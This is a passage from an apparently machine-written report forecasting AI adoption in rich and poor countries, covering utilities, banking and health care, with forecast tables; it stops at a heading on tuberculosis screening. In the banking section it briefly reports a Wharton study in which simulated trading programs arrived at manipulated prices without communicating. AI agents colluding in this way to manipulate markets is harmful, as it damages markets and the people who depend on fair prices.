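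Exposure is mostly a measure of how many people do office work, and white-collar employment alone explains 91% of its variation. Once Murugan and colleagues included white-collar employment and national income in their predictions, exposure added almost nothing. A forecaster with those two figures can skip the exposure index, at least when predicting national use. Murugan and colleagues also stress that exposure is not a forecast of adoption. A regression like this estimates how much AI a country would be expected to use now, not when its use will grow or how high it could go.

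Readiness indices measure complements more directly. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, scores 170 countries on connectivity, skills, research, industry and finance in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025). Scores mostly rise with income, but some countries score much higher than their income suggests. India ranks 36th, 76 places above its rank for income per person.

India's overall rank would mislead anyone forecasting AI use in its clinics. India ranks third in research and tenth in industry, but 99th in connectivity and 113th in skills. Research matters for building AI models, but clinics need connectivity and skills to use them, so the separate scores are a better starting point than the total. UNCTAD also recommends comparing scores rather than ranks, because differences in rank may not reflect differences in capacity.

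### Asking experts

Experts can account for things not yet in any data series, such as a law about to pass. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030.

The work-hours question is measured by the survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, now run every quarter, or by a similar study that an institute-appointed panel selects. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* quotes the question and gives the panel's medians as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027.

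The three medians also show that early adoption figures are a poor guide to the ceiling. A logistic curve through all three has a ceiling of 37% of work hours, but the 2027 median of 8% is rounded. With 8.5% the ceiling falls to 27%, and with 7.5% it rises to 97%. With 7%, growth would still be speeding up in percentage terms, so no logistic curve would fit. The medians are for particular years, so using them to work out where adoption will end up is a mistake.

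The traders on that page, who bet small amounts of play money, were much less sure than the median alone suggests. They put about a 15% chance on less than 10% of work hours and about 20% on the catch-all answer, which in practice means more than half.

The question covers only the United States, so it can inform at most one side of a comparison between countries. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers want to know how their choices would change the outcome. A health ministry, for example, might ask experts to forecast AI use in clinics with and without a programme to supply the clinics with reliable power.

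### How such forecasts have fared

Sarma and colleagues found too few AI forecasts with known outcomes to check calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Evidence of forecast reliability has to come from other technologies and from how much forecasters change their minds.

Mobile phones are the closest historical case. *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications* (2014) estimates the ceiling on subscriptions in two countries from the point where growth accelerates most, which on a logistic curve is 21.1% of the ceiling. In the first country, acceleration peaked at 28 subscriptions per 100 people, which gives a ceiling of 28/0.211, or about 133. The actual figure in 2013 was 130, well above the 100 that one phone per person would imply.

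For Slovakia, acceleration peaked somewhere between 12 and 23 subscriptions per 100 people, which implies a ceiling between 57 and 109. A second indicator put the ceiling between 109 and 189. Both exercises were also easier than real forecasting, because the data ran to 2012 and so included most of the curve.

Sandberg and colleagues collected worse cases from other fields. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly announced that the peak was near, but production has kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. In both cases the forecasters put the turning point too close to the present, the same bias that *Forecasting* describes in fitted curves. AI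 forecasters who make the same mistake will announce that adoption in poor countries is levelling off when it is only pausing.

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecaster has chosen the right curve. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated artificial data from known curves and then tried to identify which curve had produced them. How closely each curve fitted the data was an inadequate guide.

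Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two rounds held a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour, which also depends on adoption, moved from 2164 to 2116. A 48-year revision suggests that the first answer held little information, even though forecasters can learn a lot in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute's panel repeated a question from its opening round, which should make it possible to track how stable the panelists' views are.

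### What to change for a hospital, bank or utility

National figures for chatbot use are a poor basis for almost every input to a sector forecast. The adoption ceiling needs the most attention, because it determines the long-run gap and can't be estimated from early data. One way to estimate it is from complements, the other things a tool needs in order to work. Suppose that in a hypothetical country 60% of clinics have reliable power, 50% keep digital records, and a tool needs both. Between 10% and 50% of clinics can then use it, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A survey that asks each clinic about both would replace this range with a single number, without waiting ten years for adoption to level off. That ceiling would hold only for today's conditions, so the forecast should raise it as power and records improve.

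Forecasts of adoption speed should be based on data from similar organisations. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with very rapid growth in the technology sector and slow but accelerating growth elsewhere. An average across all firms would therefore overestimate the speed of adoption for most utilities and underestimate it for a software company.

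The adoption speed may also need to differ between lagging and leading countries. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) summarises models in which leading countries take most of the risk of trying something new, and lagging countries then adopt it quickly until their limited capacity slows them down. In the worked example, B would then have a higher r than A but still a lower K.

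In these sectors, the arrival date often depends on a single decision, such as a regulator's approval or a national contract. If a health ministry buys a system for all its hospitals, adoption can jump from nearly zero to most of its maximum level in a year or two. An S-curve describes adoption by many people deciding separately, so it is the wrong shape for that case. A better forecast would give the probability that the ministry signs by a certain date and a separate estimate of how many hospitals would then use the system.

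Finally, each depth of use needs its own adoption curve. Banks that let staff consult a chatbot may be near their ceiling for that use but have barely begun to use agents that act without approval. The ceiling for autonomous use may depend more on the law than on any of the complements above.

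## Electricity and water utilities

Electricity and water companies use AI for several quite different jobs, and they let it decide more in some than in others. The table sorts the main jobs by depth of use.

| Task | What the AI does | Usual depth today |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, so that operators can schedule other plants | Built into decisions people approve |
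| Maintenance planning | Estimates which transformers, pumps or turbines will fail soon | Built into decisions people approve |
| Fault and leak detection | Works out from sensor readings where a cable has failed or a pipe is leaking | Assists repair crews |
| Theft detection | Ranks customers whose meter readings look suspicious | Built into decisions; an inspector visits before anyone acts |
| Adjusting demand | Turns heating and cooling equipment down when power is scarce | Acts without approval |
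| Controlling the main grid | Proposes or makes changes to switches and power stations | Assists staff, where companies use it at all |

Companies give AI more freedom when a single mistake does little harm. Wrongly turning down a building's heating may leave people a little cold, but a wrong switching decision on the main grid could black out a region. In eight European countries, AI already manages 1.5 million heating, cooling and ventilation devices in 250,000 buildings by itself, and together they can cut demand by 2 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). That averages about 1.3 kilowatts per device, so an error with any one of them does little harm.

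Little of this is advanced AI. The International Energy Agency notes that many commercial tools in the sector still use older kinds of machine learning, though companies increasingly add language models so that staff can ask questions about their data.

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) includes a survey of grid operators in 13 countries, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance and operations, 54% to plan the grid's growth and 23% in real-time operations, where it mostly forecasts or advises. Only 8% used generative AI to diagnose faults. All four percentages are close to multiples of one-thirteenth, so there were probably about 13 respondents, which would make 23% three operators and 8% one.

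### What slows utilities down

Transformers and power lines last for decades, and companies rarely scrap working ones to get better data. If a company replaces a fortieth of its switches each year, and every new switch can take remote commands, only a quarter of its switches will have that ability after ten years. According to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, technologies from the combustion engine to solar panels took over 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Although software can spread faster than that, the equipment it would control probably can't.

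Many networks also lack sensors, whereas a gas-fired power station typically has more than 6,000. According to RMI, an American energy research organisation, most Nigerian distribution networks run on manual switches, and preventing a transformer overload can depend on someone checking the readings on site and making a phone call. Before AI could control such a network, the utility would need sensors, a link to a control room, somewhere to store the readings and switches that a computer can operate.

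Price regulation discourages companies from buying software even when it would save money. In many countries, the IEA explains, the regulator lets a utility earn a set rate of return on its capital spending. Suppose the rate is 8% and a power line is congested. A new $40 million line would earn the company $3.2 million a year at first, while a $400,000 monitoring system that frees up the same capacity would earn $32,000. Unless the regulator stops it, the company does better by building the line, even though it costs customers a hundred times as much.

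The IEA finds that most grid operators lag behind in using *dynamic line rating*, which adjusts a power line's limit to the weather because cold or windy air lets it carry more electricity. Lines can typically carry 20–30% above their fixed rating for about 90% of the year. Equipping a line costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and the American company PPL avoided $65 million in congestion costs on a single line in one year. The IEA blames the slow adoption on cautious company cultures and regulation that doesn't reward efficiency. Distrust of AI can't be the reason, because the technique doesn't need AI.

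Public ownership can slow AI adoption or speed it up. According to RMI, only 16 of sub-Saharan Africa's 70 utilities earn enough to cover their costs, and many governments make up the shortfall with subsidies. A utility that depends on subsidies buys what its ministry or a donor will pay for. But a government can also order a rollout and complete it, as China has with smart meters. China's state-owned State Grid also uses AI to optimise scheduling.

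Grid control is also difficult because supply and demand must match at every moment. When they don't, the grid's frequency drifts, and power stations may disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the mismatch worse. Human operators may have no time to correct an error. An AI controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 actions a year, so even if 99.99% of them are right, about ten will be mistakes. Most would probably be harmless, but an operator can't know in advance which ones.

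Rules add to utilities' caution. After an incident, operators must document why they made each decision, and the IEA objected in 2025 that AI systems couldn't give a clear rationale for theirs. Current language models can write a fluent rationale, but it may not match what actually produced the decision, and regulators will care whether it does. The IEA also objected that AI often ignores physical constraints. This looks easier to handle, because a company can test each proposed action in a conventional simulation before carrying it out.

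Energy companies say a lack of digital skills is the biggest barrier to using AI, but AI agents will probably ease that shortage long before anyone installs the missing sensors or fixes the pricing rules.

Water companies have less reason than grid operators to keep AI away from the controls, because tanks and reservoirs give them hours to notice a badly timed pump. Dosing drinking water with chemicals is an exception. But water companies also have less data. Rogerson's *Smart meter installations to hit 3.9bn by 2035* (2026) reports estimates by the analyst firm Transforma Insights that the world had 414 million smart water meters at the end of 2025, compared with 1.42 billion smart electricity meters.

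### Smart meters as a precedent

Smart meters, which send readings to the company automatically, are the closest precedent for AI in utilities. The same companies buy them under the same regulators, and theft detection and local forecasting depend on them. The regional estimates below come from the research firm Berg Insight, as reported in Rogerson (2025), *US smart meter penetration to top 90% by 2030*, Enlit World (for Europe), the IoT M2M Council's *Asia-Pacific heading for one billion smart electric meters* and Rogerson's *Latin America prepares for smart meter boom* (2026).

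| Region | Customers with smart electricity meters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 82% (2024) | 91% in the US and 97% in Canada by 2030 |
| Europe | More than half (2024) | About 80% by 2029 |
| Asia-Pacific | 61% (2024) | 82% by 2030 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9.7% (2025) | About 27% by 2030 |

Berg forecasts 61 million meters for Latin America in 2030, and the 27% assumes that the number of customers stays the same.

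More than 90% of Asia's smart meters are in East Asia, where China and Japan have finished their rollouts. If the rest of East Asia has nearly finished too, at most about one customer in seven elsewhere in Asia has a smart meter. By February 2026, India had installed 54.7 million of its 224 million approved meters and was behind schedule, according to Power Line's *Steady Gains* (2026).

Africa is further behind on smart meters, and Counterpoint Research's *Global smart meter installations set to surpass 3 billion by 2030* lists it among the regions with low adoption. In Nigeria, many electricity customers have no working meter of any kind. Intelpoint's *More than 8 in 10 electricity customers of Ikeja and Eko DisCos* puts the national metering rate at 57.3% at the end of 2025. At that year's pace, metering the remaining customers would take almost seven years.

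Smart-meter coverage in North America is about eight times that in Latin America, a far wider gap than the one in chatbot use between the Global North and South. The meter gap is the better starting point for forecasting the spread of AI that depends on a utility's own equipment.

Utilities may install meters but leave much of the data unused. In 2019, utilities used only 2–4% of the data they collected, according to an estimate quoted by the IEA. Prepaid meters, which cut off customers who run out of credit, can reduce electricity use. According to Duke University's *Prepaid meters promise profits for African utilities*, customers respond by changing how much they consume, which poses risks for poor households.

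Electricity is an older example of a technology that reached most countries but is still little used in many places. Comin and Mestieri estimate that by 1953 it had reached nine in ten of the countries where they could date its arrival. Seventy years later, 565 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still had no electricity, according to the Global Energy Alliance's *Structuring For The Last Mile Part I* (2026). The average American uses well over fifty times as much electricity as the average Nigerian. Nigeria's power stations could supply more, but the grid delivers only about a quarter of their capacity, and RMI finds that distributors then lose nearly half of what they receive to leaks, theft and unpaid bills.

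### What deployments have achieved

The IEA concluded in 2026 that most successes with AI so far are individual cases, not system-wide deployments, and many of the figures come from vendors. In the United States, AI tools monitor more than 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers. The IEA, citing the supplier, C3.ai, calls the reduction in outages significant but gives no figure. In Chile, a forecasting model up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard has helped the grid take in more wind power.

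In India, distribution companies use AI for fault detection, load forecasting, transformer monitoring, maintenance and theft detection, according to Renewable Watch's *Steady Gains* (2026). The clearest results are for theft detection. The share of Tata Power's inspections that found theft rose from 20–25% to 60–70% with a predictive model, according to Microsoft's *Suspected Theft Prediction*, a promotional slide. The model may be picking the most blatant cases, so the money recovered may not have risen as much.

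The savings are small so far. Adani Electricity, which supplies much of Mumbai, credits machine learning with saving 8.59 crore rupees, or about a million dollars, according to New Kerala's *Adani Electricity's AI Crackdown*. Indian distributors together lose more than 90,000 crore rupees a year, according to the India Smart Grid Forum's *AI Powered ATC Loss Monitoring* (2026), so Adani's savings equal about a ten-thousandth of that annual total.

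India's power losses fell from over 36% in 2002 to 16% in the 2024 financial year, but the country had few smart meters for most of that time, so ordinary repairs, billing and enforcement must account for most of the drop. The Core's *India's discoms turn a profit in FY25* reports that Bihar, a leader in smart meters, cut its losses from 20.3% to 15.5% in one year. The state's energy secretary credits better billing, collection and customer service along with digital systems, so AI's contribution is unknown.

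Evidence from poorer countries is thinner still. At the Peña Blanca hydroelectric plant in Honduras, AI models accurately predicted the condition of the machinery and identified potential faults before anything broke, according to the World Bank. On water, the Bank says only that AI leak detection "holds promise". Leaks are a large problem in many developing countries, and a water company that finds them with AI still needs crews, pipes and money to fix them.

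### Can a country that is building new grids leapfrog?

The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Digitalisation and AI* argues that developing countries have less outdated infrastructure and can build modern grids from the start. This is most convincing for *minigrids*, small local networks that usually combine solar panels and batteries. Operators can monitor new minigrids remotely from the first day, and customers pay by phone. A mistake would black out a village rather than a country, so a company could reasonably let AI run the batteries unattended. Sierra Leone, where 36% of people have electricity, plans 200 minigrids as part of an effort to raise that share to 80%.

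Sierra Leone's plan is one of the national energy compacts that African governments have written for Mission 300, a programme to connect 300 million people to electricity by 2030. *Mapping Mission 300*, a report by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, reviews 30 of them. About 80% include digital tools for running utilities, and a clear majority include smart metering or mobile payments, but most don't explicitly mention AI. The compacts cover only about five years, so they are fair evidence about 2030 but weak evidence about 2040.

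Leapfrogging looks much harder for the main grids, because new equipment has to work with old equipment and most of the companies can't afford it. In sub-Saharan Africa, these grids lose an estimated 26% of their power. The IEA's *Power system digitalisation is crucial for clean energy transitions* estimated that digital technology could save $1.8 trillion of grid investment worldwide by 2050, but found that developing countries were investing too little in it. These countries do want the technology, and a 2025 call for pilot projects in eight countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, drew nearly 100 applications, according to the IEA's *Digital Demand-Driven Electricity Networks Initiative*.

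A country could lead in depth of AI use while its people still have very little electricity. By 2035, AI might run every minigrid in Sierra Leone without supervision, yet each household might still get only enough power for lights, phones and a fan.

### A forecast for 2035

The table gives a plausible range for the share of electricity utilities that will use AI in each way in 2035. The ranges are judgements, not the output of a model.

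| Use of AI | North America, Europe and East Asia | India and Latin America | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff consult general-purpose models | Over 95% | Over 90% | 75–95% |
| Built into forecasting, maintenance or theft decisions | 80–95% | 45–70% | 20–40% |
| Acts alone on small equipment | 40–65% | 15–30% | 10–25%, mostly minigrids |
| Acts alone on the main grid | 5–15% | 1–5% | Under 2% |

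In the second row, the estimate in the first column starts from the nearly 70% of surveyed operators who already use AI to plan maintenance and operations. The African range starts from the 23% of utilities that cover their costs, plus some that donors will pay for. Few homes in India and Latin America have smart meters, but a utility can start using AI without them. India has installed about 80% of its approved feeder meters, which measure the power going into a whole neighbourhood and so show roughly where power is being lost.

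These figures assume that AI keeps getting better and cheaper and that meter rollouts roughly follow the forecasts above. They also assume that regulators still want a person to answer for real-time decisions and keep rewarding equipment more than software. Better models alone would raise the second row most, in places that have data but few engineers. If regulators let companies keep part of the savings from software, the third row could rise by half. A large blackout caused by an AI controller would probably hold the last row near zero for years.

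For water companies, the second row should be perhaps 15 points lower everywhere because these companies have fewer sensors. AI that runs pumps unattended may still become common before AI that runs main grids does.

The best indicator for rich countries is the share of grid operators who use AI in real time (23%), provided that a repeat survey separates AI that gives advice from AI that acts. If by 2028 several operators let AI switch equipment on the main grid without approval, the 5–15% in the last row is too low. In Africa, the metering rate is a better indicator. Nigeria's should reach about 75% by the end of 2028 if it keeps to its 2025 pace, and a rate still near 60% would mean that the estimates in the African column are too high.

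## Banking and payments

Banks face few of the physical obstacles that slow utilities. A payment or a loan is already a digital record, so software can act on it without new sensors or switches. Banks also learn fairly soon whether a prediction was right, because customers report fraud within weeks and borrowers miss payments within months. Those outcomes help train the next model. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that financial firms also want to cut costs and keep up with competitors.

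Finance's apparent lead in AI adoption depends on which firms a survey covers. In early 2025, 21% of British firms in finance and real estate used AI, against 16% of all firms, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. A few months earlier, the Bank of England had found that 75% of the regulated firms it surveyed used AI. Those firms tend to be larger than the estate agents and small brokers in the government's sample, and large British firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones.

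In the Bank's series, the share of firms using any AI rises from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of about 0.37 per year passes close to all three points and reaches 93% in 2028. With adoption nearly complete, banks now differ in how much they use AI and how much they let it decide.

### Large and small, rich and poor

The widest international survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to them and 130 regulators. The BIS and the International Monetary Fund helped with the survey but had no access to the raw data.

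In high-income countries, 51% of firms said they were scaling up AI or transforming their business with it, compared with 32% elsewhere. This ratio of 1.6 is far below the factor of eight between Danish and Romanian firms, but it is probably too low. Firms volunteered to take part, and those keen on AI were more likely to answer. The sample outside high-income countries also seems to contain more fintechs (young technology-based financial companies), which use AI more than established banks do.

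Size both helps and hinders AI adoption. Among firms with more than 50 employees, 43% had reached the two advanced stages, compared with 34% of smaller firms. Most of the larger firms have at least six people working on AI, while most of the smaller ones have five or fewer. But 47% of fintechs were at an advanced stage, compared with 30% of established institutions, although most fintechs that gave a figure spent under $100,000 a year on AI. Established institutions have bigger budgets but older computer systems, and 49% of them complained about the quality or availability of their data, compared with 34% of fintechs.

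Quick returns explain early adoption less well than they seem to. In the same survey, 40% of firms said AI had raised their profits and 43% saw no change. Returns seem to depend on what the AI is used for.

### What banks let AI do

The percentages below come from the Cambridge survey. The last column is a judgement about common practice.

| Use | Piloting or developing | Fully deployed | Usual depth |
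|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 33% | 42% | Assists staff, or proposes changes that people approve |
| Customer service | 46% | 27% | Acts alone on simple questions |
| Fraud detection | 28% | 29% | Acts alone on single payments |
| Credit scoring | 28% | 26% | People approve large loans; software decides small ones |
| Trading and portfolio analysis | 24% | 8% | Assists staff |

Fraud detection goes deepest because of simple arithmetic. Suppose letting a fraudulent payment through costs a bank L, and blocking a genuine one costs it c in lost business and annoyed customers. If software puts the probability of fraud at p, blocking is cheaper when

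p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (L + c)

If wrongly blocking a $200 payment costs $5 in customer annoyance, blocking saves money when the chance of fraud is above 2.4%. At that threshold, 40 of every 41 blocked payments are genuine. If the bank handles ten million payments a day and its software flags 1% of them, checking each flagged payment by hand for five minutes would take over a thousand full-time staff, and customers would have to wait at the till during the checks.

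Fraud and credit models don't need advanced AI. They mostly use older machine learning, which finds patterns in past transactions whose outcome the bank already knows. General-purpose models matter more in customer service and software. Human approval of AI-written code may become a formality, since researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warn that AI now writes code faster than people can properly review it.

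AI adoption is shallowest in trading of the five areas, even though simple rule-based programs have traded without human approval for decades. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, and fewer than one in ten British firms expect AI agents to execute trades within a year. The same article describes a Wharton study in which simulated trading programs arrived at manipulated prices without communicating with one another. A bank can't easily rule out this behavior by testing only its own program.

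Caution holds banks back more than a shortage of products does. In the Cambridge survey, half of the AI sellers, and 60% of those specializing in finance, offer at least one product that acts without approval of each case. Only 2% of British firms give their agents high autonomy. The two figures cover different groups, and sellers reported the most autonomous setting they offer, not the one their customers choose. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that better agents alone won't raise the 2% very quickly.

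### Cards, cash machines and mobile money

Older banking technologies followed the historical pattern. Barclays opened the first cash machine in London in 1967, and fifty years later the machines were common in rich countries and scarce in poor ones. The table uses 2017 figures from the World Bank's Global Findex survey for cards and mobile money, and rounded figures from the IMF's Financial Access Survey for cash machines.

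| Country | Cash machines per 100,000 adults | Adults with a credit card | Adults with a mobile money account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | about 130 | 65% | not asked |
| Brazil | about 110 | 27% | 5% |
| South Africa | about 70 | 9% | 19% |
| India | about 20 | 3% | 2% |
| Nigeria | about 15 | 3% | 6% |
| Kenya | about 10 | 6% | 73% |

Kenya ranks last for cash machines, but more Kenyans had mobile money than Britons had credit cards. Kenya's use of mobile money is the hardest case to reconcile with the rule that poorer countries adopt technologies late and use them little.

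The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer hands cash to a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone account. The customer can then send money through a menu on a basic phone, and the recipient collects cash from another shopkeeper. Safaricom holds an equal sum in commercial banks. The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri surveyed a panel of Kenyan households from 2008, and the share using M-Pesa rose from 43% to 70% between the first two survey rounds.

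Several conditions helped. Many Kenyans worked in cities and sent money to families in the countryside, often by bus driver or by post. Safaricom had most of the country's phone customers, so people could expect their relatives to be on the same network, and it already had dealers selling airtime almost everywhere. Kenya's central bank let it start the service without a banking licence. Customers still needed places to deposit and withdraw cash, so Safaricom signed up shopkeepers to provide them.

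The same service failed where those conditions were absent. In South Africa, Vodacom launched M-Pesa in 2010, hoping for 10 million users, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active users. More South Africans than Kenyans already had bank accounts, and the rules required Vodacom to partner with a bank. Nigeria's central bank long kept phone companies from running mobile money themselves, and adoption stayed low. M-Pesa also closed in India, Romania and Albania. A forecaster who uses M-Pesa as a reference class for AI should count these attempts too, because Kenya is the best result out of many.

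Mobile money also made AI more useful in lending. In 2012 Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched M-Shwari, which scored borrowers on their phone and M-Pesa records and charged a 7.5% fee. On a $30 loan the fee is $2.25, less than a loan officer's time would cost, so a lender can offer such loans only if software makes the decision. Banks in poorer countries may therefore let software decide a larger share of their loans without human review than banks in rich countries do, because their loans are smaller.

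### India's UPI and Brazil's Pix

M-Pesa depended on one dominant company. India and Brazil achieved a similar result through public bodies, with systems that let customers of any two banks pay each other within seconds.

The National Payments Corporation of India, which the central bank and a group of banks set up, launched the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) in 2016. By August 2025, Indians were using it to make about 20 billion payments a month, or roughly 14 per person. UPI users need a bank account, and the government had first expanded access to accounts. The share of adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, according to Findex.

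Brazil's central bank launched its instant payment system, Pix, in November 2020, made it free for individuals and required every institution with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join. By February 2022, two-thirds of Brazilian adults had used it, according to a 2022 BIS bulletin. Credit cards had reached 27% of adults after several decades. According to the bulletin, a Pix payment cost shops an average of 0.22% of its value, compared with 2.2% for a credit card payment.

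These systems show that a government can make adoption nearly immediate instead of gradual when it controls the rules, the price and the connection between firms. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a central bank that runs a shared fraud-detection service and requires every bank to use it. Small banks would then get the same protection as large ones on the same day. A central bank can't do the same for uses that depend on each bank's own records, such as lending to businesses.

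### Supervisors are further apart than banks

In the Cambridge survey, 33% of regulators in high-income countries had reached an advanced stage of using AI themselves, compared with 10% elsewhere. That ratio of 3.3 is twice the one for firms. Nearly half of all regulators surveyed use no cloud computing, and a quarter use no general-purpose models.

Most supervisors also know little about how deeply banks use AI. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It was published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies. A large majority of the authorities collected data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and they didn't share a definition of AI. The report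 suggests tracking how far decisions are automated. Until authorities do that with common questions, no other country will have a figure comparable to Britain's for autonomous agents.

The sample covers the members of the Board, which are mostly large economies. Supervisors in small and poor countries probably know less.

### The same few suppliers

Small banks can adopt advanced AI quickly because they rent it. The Swiss regulator found in 2022 and 2024 that many smaller institutions rely entirely on outside suppliers for AI, according to the Financial Stability Board. In the Cambridge survey, 66% of AI sellers said a typical customer goes from purchase to full use within six months. A utility that replaces a fortieth of its switches each year can't adopt AI nearly that fast.

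Renting also spares banks the problem of ageing versions, as long as the supplier serves their country and their own systems can accept the new model. The price is uniformity. Some 76% of financial firms in the Cambridge survey used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. OpenAI's share was 79% in high-income countries and 74% elsewhere, so firms in the two groups differ much more in how heavily they use AI than in whose AI they use. The clearest difference is a preference for cheaper or open models outside the rich countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, had 18% of firms there and 11% in high-income countries. (The survey's striking figure of 21% for sub-Saharan Africa rests on eight firms.)

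British financial firms' reliance on outside AI suppliers has grown fast. Outside companies implemented 17% of AI uses in 2022 and 33% in 2024, while the three most-named model suppliers' share of all mentions rose from 18% to 44%. By 2026, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to the latest survey (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, and only 24% of firms say they understand their third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网.

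Banks that rent the same model may also make the same mistakes and react to news in the same way. Direct evidence is scarce. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes and price swings change when ChatGPT is down. This shows that many traders already rely on one product, but not that the product makes them trade alike. The effects of a shared supplier's failure depend on risk exposure as much as on adoption.

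### A forecast for 2030

The ranges below are judgements about the share of banks and large payment companies that will use AI in each way at the end of 2030.

| Use of AI | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff consult general-purpose models | Over 95% | 85–95% | 60–85% |
| Software blocks suspicious payments without approval | 85–95% | 65–85% | 35–60% |
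| Software alone decides most small consumer loans | 45–65% | 40–65% | 20–45% |
| AI agents trade or move customers' money without approval | 10–25% | 5–15% | Under 5% |

The second row starts from the 57% of surveyed firms that already use or test AI for fraud detection. Many of the others are fund managers and similar firms that handle few payments, so the share among banks should be higher. The third row is the only one where middle-income countries roughly match rich ones, and M-Shwari illustrates why. The last row starts from Britain's 2%, on the assumption that firms will grow more confident as agents improve but a person will remain answerable for large losses.

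These forecasts depend on foreign banks keeping access to American and Chinese models. If suppliers or governments restricted that access, the figures in the last row would fall most in middle-income countries. The second row would barely change, because banks can run older fraud models on their own computers. A large loss caused by an autonomous agent would probably keep the last row below 5% everywhere for some years. The Financial Stability Board published 12 sound practices for AI in October, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026), but the board can't bind national regulators, so their reactions to such a loss would differ.

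The indicator to watch is the gap in advanced AI use between high-income and other countries, now 51% against 32%, recalculated for established banks alone so that changes in the mix of fintechs don't affect it. The forecast implies that the ratio of the two rates will fall towards 1.3 by 2030. If the ratio for established banks is above 2 in the next Cambridge survey, the forecast ranges for middle-income and low-income countries are too high.

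## Health care

Low-income countries have 910 radiologists in total, while high-income countries have about 128,600. According to the World Bank, that is 1 per million people compared with 104, and adequate care requires at least 100. AI saves specialists some time in well-staffed hospitals, but in many district hospitals it would read X-rays that no specialist would ever see.

Poor countries have often gone without medical technology they badly needed, though. Scanners and vaccines are the two most useful precedents, and they spread very differently.

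### Scanners and vaccines

A London hospital carried out the first CT scan of a patient in 1971. Half a century later, low-income countries had less than one CT scanner per million people and high-income countries had almost 40, according to the World Health Organization. Malawi got its first MRI scanner in 2008, 31 years after the first MRI images of a living person. In *Survey of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Availability in West Africa* (2018), Ogbole, Adeyomoye and colleagues counted 84 MRI scanners for about 370 million people, or 0.2 per million. Japan has more than 50 per million.

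Vaccines began with similar delays, but these mostly shrank. The table uses Kenya as an example.

| Vaccine | First licensed or used in the US or Britain | Routine use in Kenya | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 1981 | 2001 | 20 years |
| Hib (a cause of meningitis) | 1987 | 2001 | 14 years |
| Pneumococcal | 2000 | 2011 | 11 years |
| Rotavirus (current vaccines) | 2006 | 2014 | 8 years |
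| HPV | 2006 | 2019 | 13 years |
| Covid-19 | December 2020 | March 2021 | 3 months |

HPV is the exception, partly because the world ran short of doses.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, began work in 2000. It pools poor countries' vaccine orders and pays most of the cost, and each country contributes a share that rises with its income. For the pneumococcal vaccine, donors promised manufacturers $1.5 billion in return for a long-term price of at most $3.50 a dose, when the American price was around $100. Kenya introduced the vaccine in 2011. China, by then too rich for Gavi's support, still did not include it in its free national programme in 2024. Because China is richer than Kenya, Gavi's help probably explains much of the difference.

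Childhood vaccine use in poorer countries has also largely caught up. In 2023, about 80% of infants in the countries Gavi supports got all three doses of the basic childhood vaccine, compared with about 94% in high-income countries. Access to Covid-19 vaccines was much less equal. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries, because rich countries had bought most of the early supply.

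Medical AI partly resembles both precedents. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a donor could supply a whole country, as Gavi does with vaccines. But software that reads X-rays is useless without an X-ray machine. Unlike vaccines, AI also needs to be adapted to each place.

### Tuberculosis screening

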